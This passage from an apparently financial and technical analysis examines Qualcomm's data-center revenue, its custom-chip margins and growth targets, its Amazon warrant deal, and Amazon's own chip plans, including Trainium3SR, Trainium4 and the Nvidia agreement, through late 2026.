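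Handsets, cars and connected devices account for all $9.015 billion of the chip division's revenue, so that total can't include a separate $650 million from data centers. Qualcomm might instead have reported data center revenue outside the chip division. Its total adjusted revenue was $1.427 billion higher than its chip revenue, and that difference includes patent licensing and everything else. If $650 million of it came from data centers, at most $777 million came from licensing, down from $1.3 billion in the June quarter, and no account of the results mentions such a steep fall.

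Another line could not easily have included $650 million of data-center revenue either. Sales to makers of connected devices grew by only about $70 million from a year earlier, so they could have included that much only if the rest of that business had shrunk by about a third.

Wheatley also wrote that Qualcomm's revenue rose 8 percent, when it fell, and gave the middle of the forecast for December as $10.48 billion, when the middle of the published range is $10.8 billion. The $650 million figure was probably another mistake.

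Qualcomm already had some data-center revenue, mostly from Alphawave's connectivity products. Prior wrote in September that licensing and the main chip division together made up 98.4 percent of revenue in the June quarter and that data centers made up the rest, which would be about $160 million. Qualcomm included data-center sales in its December-quarter forecast for the chip division, so comparisons with earlier quarters will need care.

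If these connectivity sales stay at about $160 million, custom chips and other new products will have to bring in nearly $500 million in the December quarter. Qualcomm began shipping AI processors to cloud data centers in October, according to Prior. The September quarter's results therefore don't show how its custom-chip business is doing.

### Rasgon and the profit margin

Stacy Rasgon, an analyst at Bernstein who had pressed Palkhiwala about Apple in July, said after the November results that Qualcomm's "margin outlook is lousy" (Prior). Bernstein sells research and trading services to investors, so it benefits commercially from attention, but it has no obvious commercial reason to favor a negative view of Qualcomm.

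Rasgon was responding to the results, not to the Amazon agreement. The chip division's pretax margin had fallen from 29 percent to 24 percent in a year. Revenue also fell, so pretax profit dropped from roughly $2.8 billion to $2.2 billion. Qualcomm had not yet started shipping Amazon's custom chips, so they did not contribute to the decline. The costs of wafers, packaging and memory had risen. In its annual report, Qualcomm partly blamed demand from AI and data centers for its suppliers' higher costs, according to EconoTimes.

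Palkhiwala expects the division's gross margin to return to between 48 and 50 percent by the March quarter. Qualcomm has raised its own prices and expects the full benefit in the second half of fiscal 2027, which starts around the end of March. The plan is reasonable, but customers in a shrinking phone market may respond to higher prices by buying fewer or cheaper chips.

Custom chips will make it harder to reach that range. If their gross margin is 35 percent and that of Qualcomm's other chips is 49 percent, $650 million of data-center sales would lower the division's average by about 1 percentage point. The reduction would grow with data-center sales, to around 2.5 points by the September 2027 quarter, when those sales would have to be about $2 billion.

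Operating margin, which also counts research and overheads, is a fairer measure of this business. Suppose Qualcomm sells a custom chip for $100 and spends $65 on making it and $5 on research and overheads, leaving $30. A phone chip sold at the same price that takes $51 to make and $25 of research and overheads would leave only $24. This is why Qualcomm expects custom chips to raise the division's operating margin. Most of the evidence will come only after it has delivered them in volume.

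The difference in gross margin also affects Amon's claim, in an interview with Reuters, that revenue outside handsets will "replace Apple entirely". Qualcomm is losing more than $5 billion a year in revenue from Apple. If that business earned an average gross margin, it brought in about $2.5 billion of gross profit, while $5 billion of data-center sales at 35 percent would bring in $1.75 billion. Data centers alone would replace the revenue from Apple but not the profit. Growth in cars and connected devices could cover the rest. Qualcomm's forecast implies that they will add about $2.5 billion of revenue in fiscal 2027, which would yield some $1.2 billion of gross profit at an average margin.

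Newman and Rasgon could both be right, since Newman was discussing Qualcomm's position in a new market and Rasgon its profit over the next few quarters. Rasgon's criticism has more evidence so far, because Qualcomm has already reported the lower margin but no results yet include the Amazon business.

### The pace the targets require

With $650 million in the first quarter of fiscal 2027, Qualcomm would need $4.35 billion from the other three to reach $5 billion. If sales grew at a steady rate, each quarter would have to be about 46 percent larger than the one before:

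$0.65 billion + $0.95 billion + $1.38 billion + $2.02 billion = $5 billion

This is very fast, but new chips often sell this way, because a customer starts with small deliveries and orders more once the chips work in its servers. Qualcomm also had purchase orders from both of its large custom-chip customers by July. A one-quarter delay would do a lot of harm, though, because 40 percent of the year's revenue would come in the last three months.

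After that, the pace could slow. If data-center revenue reached $2 billion in the September 2027 quarter, it would need to grow about 10 percent a quarter to reach $15 billion in fiscal 2029. Annual revenue would have to triple in two years, an average increase of 73 percent a year.

Reaching the $60 billion ceiling in Amazon's warrant would take an average of $6 billion a year, or 40 percent of the 2029 target. Amazon's purchases would almost certainly start well below that average. The next table shows what Amazon would need to spend each year from fiscal 2030 to 2036 to reach the ceiling before the warrant expires. It assumes that Qualcomm meets both targets, with revenue of about $8.7 billion in the year between them, and that Amazon accounts for a fixed share of the total.

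| Amazon's share of data-center revenue | Amazon's spending in fiscal 2029 | Total by September 2029 | Needed each year afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | $3 billion | $5.7 billion | $7.8 billion |
| 40% | $6 billion | $11.5 billion | $6.9 billion |
| 60% | $9 billion | $17.2 billion | $6.1 billion |

A 20 percent share would mean $1 billion of purchases in fiscal 2027, the minimum Qualcomm expected from each of its two large customers. To reach $60 billion, Amazon would then have to spend more than two and a half times as much each year after 2029 as in 2029. With a 40 percent share, it would need to increase its spending only slightly. So Qualcomm could meet both of its targets with Amazon as a major customer and still fall far short of $60 billion.

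Qualcomm also aims for adjusted earnings of more than $18 a share in fiscal 2029 (Qualcomm, 2026). It earned $10.54 a share in fiscal 2026, 12 percent less than the year before, so reaching $18 would take growth of almost 20 percent a year. If data centers brought in $15 billion at an operating margin of 25 percent, they would add roughly $3 a share after tax, or about two-fifths of the increase. The rest would have to come from cars, connected devices, a recovery in phones or fewer shares.

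### Early December

Qualcomm's shares closed at $165.68 shortly before 4 December, according to Prior. That was 2 percent below their price before the Amazon announcement and about a third below their high of about $249 in May. They had returned almost nothing over twelve months, even with dividends, while the S&P 500 had returned about 10 percent. Amazon's paper gain on the 3.75 million shares that vested at signing had fallen from $48 million at the close on 8 September to about $17 million.

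A shareholder who bought on news of the Amazon deal and kept the shares had lost money. But Qualcomm's phone business and margins also worsened during those three months, so the fall in the share price doesn't mean investors had decided the deal was worthless.

Qualcomm will report its December-quarter results on 2 February 2027. They should be the first to include revenue from chip sales to Amazon, but they may not show the amount. US accounting rules require a company to disclose when a single customer provides 10 percent or more of its revenue, which for Qualcomm is more than $4 billion a year. Amazon could buy $1 billion of chips in fiscal 2027 and remain far below that level, so investors may have to rely on what Qualcomm chooses to tell them.

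## Amazon's chip plans since the deal, September to December 2026

In the three months after the deal, Amazon said a lot about its own chips and very little about Qualcomm. On 1 December AWS, its cloud business, introduced an in-house chip for decode, the stage of inference in which a model generates its answer. Decode had seemed the most obvious gap for Qualcomm to fill, because Amazon's earlier plan for fast decoding relied on another outside supplier, Cerebras.

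### What Amazon has said about Qualcomm

On the day of the deal, an AWS vice president said the collaboration would make Amazon's infrastructure faster and more cost-effective. In its third-quarter results of 29 October, Amazon (2026) listed Qualcomm among more than 20 organizations with which it had signed "new AWS agreements".

Qualcomm's entry on the list could refer to either half of its agreement with Amazon, or both. Most of the organizations listed rent computers from AWS, so the entry may refer only to Qualcomm's plan to do more of its chip design there. But the list also includes Nvidia, which had just agreed to supply AWS with more processors, and a similar list in Amazon's first-quarter report included Cerebras.

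*AWS re:Invent CEO Keynote* (Haranas, 2026) lists the main hardware announcements that AWS chief executive Matt Garman made at re:Invent, the company's main conference, held every December. None of them involves Qualcomm, and Amazon does not appear to have named Qualcomm as the supplier of any product or cloud service. Qualcomm's chips could still be in Amazon's data centers. AWS sells Trainium under its own name, although Marvell and Alchip did much of the work on it, and it could do the same with a Qualcomm chip.

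It is also unclear how Amazon values its warrant to buy Qualcomm shares. Amazon's annual reports have usually given a single fair value for all its warrants in other companies, so a separate figure for this one is unlikely. Its fair value changes with Qualcomm's share price, and the Black-Scholes formula, with the same assumptions as before, puts the vested part at about $270 million in early December. That is about 1 percent of Amazon's operating income for the third quarter, so Amazon has little reason to discuss it.

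### Demand and spending

AWS's sales grew 39 percent to $46 billion in the third quarter. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, expects growth of more than 40 percent in both 2027 and 2028, which would roughly double AWS's sales in two years. Jassy said inference already brings in "well over" half of AWS's AI revenue (Millward, 2026, *Amazon Q3 Earnings*). Amazon therefore has a fast-growing need for the kind of chip Qualcomm has agreed to supply.

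*Amazon Says It Will Start Selling Its AI Chips to Other Companies* (Ehsan, 2026) reports that Amazon's Trainium and Graviton chips were bringing in more than $25 billion a year. Jassy had already given that figure in July, when he said the business was growing by triple-digit percentages, according to *AWS chip business passes US$25 billion run rate* (Chen, 2026). Customers' spending commitments had risen more than 20-fold in a year. AWS's total backlog of signed contracts was $578 billion, up from $496 billion a quarter earlier.

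Jassy also said AWS was installing an AI chip about every 14 seconds. That comes to about 2.25 million a year, only slightly more than the 2.1 million Amazon deployed in the year to spring 2026. Computing capacity is growing faster than the number of chips because newer chips do much more work than older ones. Jassy said customers were taking new capacity almost as fast as AWS installed it, so limited supply seems to explain the small increase in chips.

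Amazon still expects capital spending of about $220 billion in 2026, up from $128 billion in 2025 (D'Innocenzio, 2026, *Amazon offers cautious view after disappointing 3Q results*). Jassy expects to spend "meaningfully more" in 2027. He said Amazon had planned its spending for the next eight to ten quarters and could foresee its largest deals for power and data-center capacity into 2029. If Amazon bought $1 billion of Qualcomm chips in a year, that would be less than half a percent of its 2026 capital spending.

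In the year to September, Amazon spent $42.4 billion more on property and equipment than its operations brought in as cash. A supplier that can lower the cost of inference is therefore welcome, but it has to be cheaper than Trainium.

### Selling Trainium to other companies

Jassy had raised the possibility of selling Trainium chips for use outside Amazon's cloud in April and July. On the October call he said Amazon would start these sales in late 2027 and expected "a very significant business". Ehsan notes that Jassy did not name a buyer, price, volume or chip generation. Xie, Ahmad and Chu (2026) write in *The Everything Store Now Sells Annapurna Silicon* that the chip will be Trainium3. Its successor is due at about the same time, so Amazon could sell both.

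Jassy acknowledged that renting out a chip for five or six years can bring in more money than selling it. A sale brings in cash immediately, which matters more when Amazon is spending so much. But each chip that Amazon sells is one that AWS can't rent out, and Amazon can make only a limited number. Jassy said the makers of advanced chips all depend on one manufacturer, and that "everybody gets an allocation". He was evidently referring to TSMC, which makes Trainium.

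If Amazon carries out the plan and sells some of its Trainium chips to outside data centers, AWS will need replacements, and Qualcomm could supply some of them. But Amazon will also become a direct competitor, because Qualcomm hopes to sell its AI200 and AI250 accelerators to many of the same data centers. Amazon may therefore be reluctant to tell Qualcomm much about its own future chips.

### Amazon's own decode chip

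The new decode system is called Trainium3SR. *AWS unveils Trainium3SR to bring faster inference* (Dotson, 2026) explains that Trainium3 handles prefill (reading the prompt) and a new Amazon chip handles decode. Amazon announced the same division of work with Cerebras in March, with a Cerebras machine handling decode. Like that machine, the new chip relies on fast on-chip memory (SRAM).

AWS demonstrated the system with Ergo, a new Amazon language model that anyone can download. Ergo produces 400 tokens per second on Trainium3 alone and up to 2,200 with the new chip. Xie and colleagues report that it has 1.1 trillion weights but uses only 55 billion of them for each token. If each weight takes up one byte, the memory has to deliver:

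55 gigabytes per token × 2,200 tokens per second = 121 terabytes per second

That is as much as about 25 Trainium3 chips can read from their memory at full speed. Amazon could spread the work over more Trainium3 chips, but the chips would then spend more time exchanging partial results. It could also reduce the amount of data read by storing the weights in fewer bits, or by guessing several tokens at once and then checking them.

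SRAM chips hold little data. If each held 500 megabytes, for example, Amazon would need 2,200 of them to keep all of Ergo's weights in SRAM at one byte per weight. Many users can share those chips, but the approach mainly suits customers who will pay extra for speed, such as programmers waiting for an AI agent to finish writing code.

This gives Qualcomm's High Bandwidth Compute (HBC) a chance to compete. Qualcomm's target for one AI250 card is 133 terabytes per second, slightly more than Ergo needs in this example, and stacked memory holds far more than SRAM. If HBC works as planned, it could offer fast decoding with fewer chips and more room for long documents. But Qualcomm would have to show that HBC was better than Trainium3SR, which AWS opened to customers in a limited preview on 1 December. AWS plans to add capacity over the following months.

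Qualcomm may be making the SRAM chip for Amazon. The dates fit well, since Qualcomm was already in production with Amazon in September and began shipping AI processors to cloud data centers in October. An SRAM chip also doesn't need the memory stacks and complicated packaging that Qualcomm has little experience with. However, Amazon could have used Alchip or gone directly to TSMC, and Qualcomm's October shipments could have gone to another customer. Neither Amazon nor Qualcomm appears to have said who manufactures the chip.

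### Trainium4, Graviton5 and the network

Amazon also raised its targets for Trainium4, which it expects to put into production in the second half of 2027. In 2025 it had aimed for six times the computing performance of Trainium3 and four times the memory bandwidth, according to 智东西's *AWS年终技术演讲炸场！自研AI芯片性能飙10倍，智能体重构云计算底座* (2026). It now aims for ten times the performance and five times the bandwidth. The table combines these new targets with the Trainium3 specifications that AWS published in 2025.

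| | Trainium3 | Trainium4 target |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic on 4-bit numbers | Baseline | 10 times as fast |
| Memory | 144 GB | 288 GB |
| Memory speed | 4.9 TB/s | About 24.5 TB/s |
| Largest group of linked chips | 144 | 1,152 |
| Power efficiency | Baseline | Twice as good |

At 24.5 terabytes per second, one Trainium4 could read a 70-gigabyte model 350 times a second, compared with 70 times for Trainium3. Any Qualcomm inference chip will therefore have to meet a higher standard by late 2027. But Trainium4's arithmetic speed will improve twice as much as its memory speed, so more of its computing capacity will sit idle during decode when there are few users, and Amazon will still have reason to use a separate decode chip alongside it.

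智东西 also reports that AWS used AI agents to run hundreds of experiments on Trainium4's power consumption. Circuit work that used to take months took less than a week, and one important training circuit became 30 percent more energy-efficient. If Annapurna, Amazon's chip-design subsidiary, can develop more chips with the same number of engineers, Amazon has less need for Qualcomm's designers, though it would still need wafers.

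The other new products include servers with Graviton5, the latest version of Amazon's general-purpose CPU. Some have up to 3 terabytes of fast memory, and Dotson lists chip design among their uses, so Qualcomm could rent them for its engineers. AWS has also agreed to offer Nvidia's Vera CPU. These two CPUs make a large Amazon order for Qualcomm's server CPU, planned for 2028, even less likely.

Amazon's network plans look better for Qualcomm. Garman introduced Nitro v7, the newest version of the card that connects AWS servers to the network. It handles up to 1.6 terabits per second, four times as much as its predecessor and the same speed that Qualcomm's press release gives for the optical links. Amazon could provide that speed with one 1.6T link or several slower ones, so Nitro v7 doesn't guarantee demand for 1.6T optical chips, but the networks around these servers will have to carry much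 more data.

A Trainium4 system with 1,152 chips may also need fiber, because it will not fit in one rack. AWS described a box for its data-center network that rearranges optical fibers without using power. The box presumably contains no DSPs, but the optical modules at the ends of the fibers normally contain them.

### Amazon's larger agreement with Nvidia

On 27 August, 12 days before the Qualcomm announcement, AWS and Nvidia expanded their agreement. AWS plans to install two million Nvidia GPUs in 2027 and 2028, in addition to the million or more it had already planned, according to IT168's *亚马逊云科技和英伟达扩大战略合作，共建下一代AI基础设施* (2026). Garman repeated the plan at re:Invent and introduced servers with Nvidia's newest GPUs. The additional GPUs average a million a year, about 44 percent of the rate at which AWS was installing AI chips of all kinds in October.

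These purchases leave less room for Qualcomm, but they also show that Amazon will buy very large numbers of competing chips when customers want them. However, many customers already have software for Nvidia's GPUs and ask for them by name, while hardly any have software for a Qualcomm data-center chip. Amazon would therefore probably have to use Qualcomm's chip in a service such as Bedrock, where customers choose a model and don't need to know what hardware runs it.

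Under another part of the Nvidia agreement, Annapurna will work with Nvidia and memory suppliers to use NVHBM, Nvidia's customized high-bandwidth memory, with Trainium. Nvidia promises higher speed and lower energy use, the same main advantages Qualcomm claims for HBC. If NVHBM delivers enough of both, Amazon will have less reason to switch to HBC, an unfamiliar kind of memory. But the agreement also shows that Annapurna is willing to use a competitor's technology in its own chips.

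In its October results, Amazon listed OpenAI among the other companies with new AWS agreements. Amazon had added several OpenAI models to Bedrock, along with newer Claude models from Anthropic. More models bring more inference work to AWS, and Bedrock handled almost 17 times as many tokens as a year earlier. Some of that work could go to Qualcomm's chips, but Anthropic and OpenAI have reserved large amounts of Trainium capacity.

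### Extra capacity or a rival?

Amazon's announcements since September fit better with Qualcomm helping Amazon make more of its own designs than with Qualcomm replacing work that other suppliers and Annapurna do. Customers want more chips than AWS can install, and Jassy blames limited manufacturing. Amazon has also increased the number of AI chips it designs itself and plans to sell some of them. Given those plans, Amazon has more use for another way to get its designs manufactured than for another company's inference architecture.

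The main weakness of this explanation is that Qualcomm may not have many wafers to spare for Amazon. Any wafers that the phone slump has freed may be for a different manufacturing process, and Qualcomm's chief executive said in November that the company would do better with more supply.

Even if Qualcomm only helps to produce Amazon's designs, it competes with Alchip and Marvell for that work, and with Marvell in optical chips, though Amazon may be growing fast enough to give all three companies more business.

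There is much less evidence that Qualcomm is replacing Annapurna's work. AWS introduced its own decode chip at re:Invent, when it could easily have introduced one from Qualcomm. Xie and colleagues also report that Trainium3 beat Nvidia's GB300 on performance per dollar in InferenceX, a public test of inference hardware. This result supports Jassy's claim that Amazon's chips save money and makes replacing them harder to justify.

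However, Annapurna can't count on AWS to use only its chips. In December 2025 Amazon moved it into a separate organization under Peter DeSantis, who reports to Jassy, not Garman. Xie and colleagues say it now has its own profit and loss account. AWS might therefore find it easier to compare Annapurna's chips with an outside supplier's and choose the cheaper ones, although Jassy can still overrule AWS.

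Qualcomm will probably have its best chance to supply more than manufacturing with the chips that follow Trainium4. By then Amazon could have tested HBC and compared it with SRAM and NVHBM. Amazon could put HBC in a chip that Annapurna designs. Qualcomm would then replace the memory supplier and perhaps part of the decode chip, but not Annapurna.
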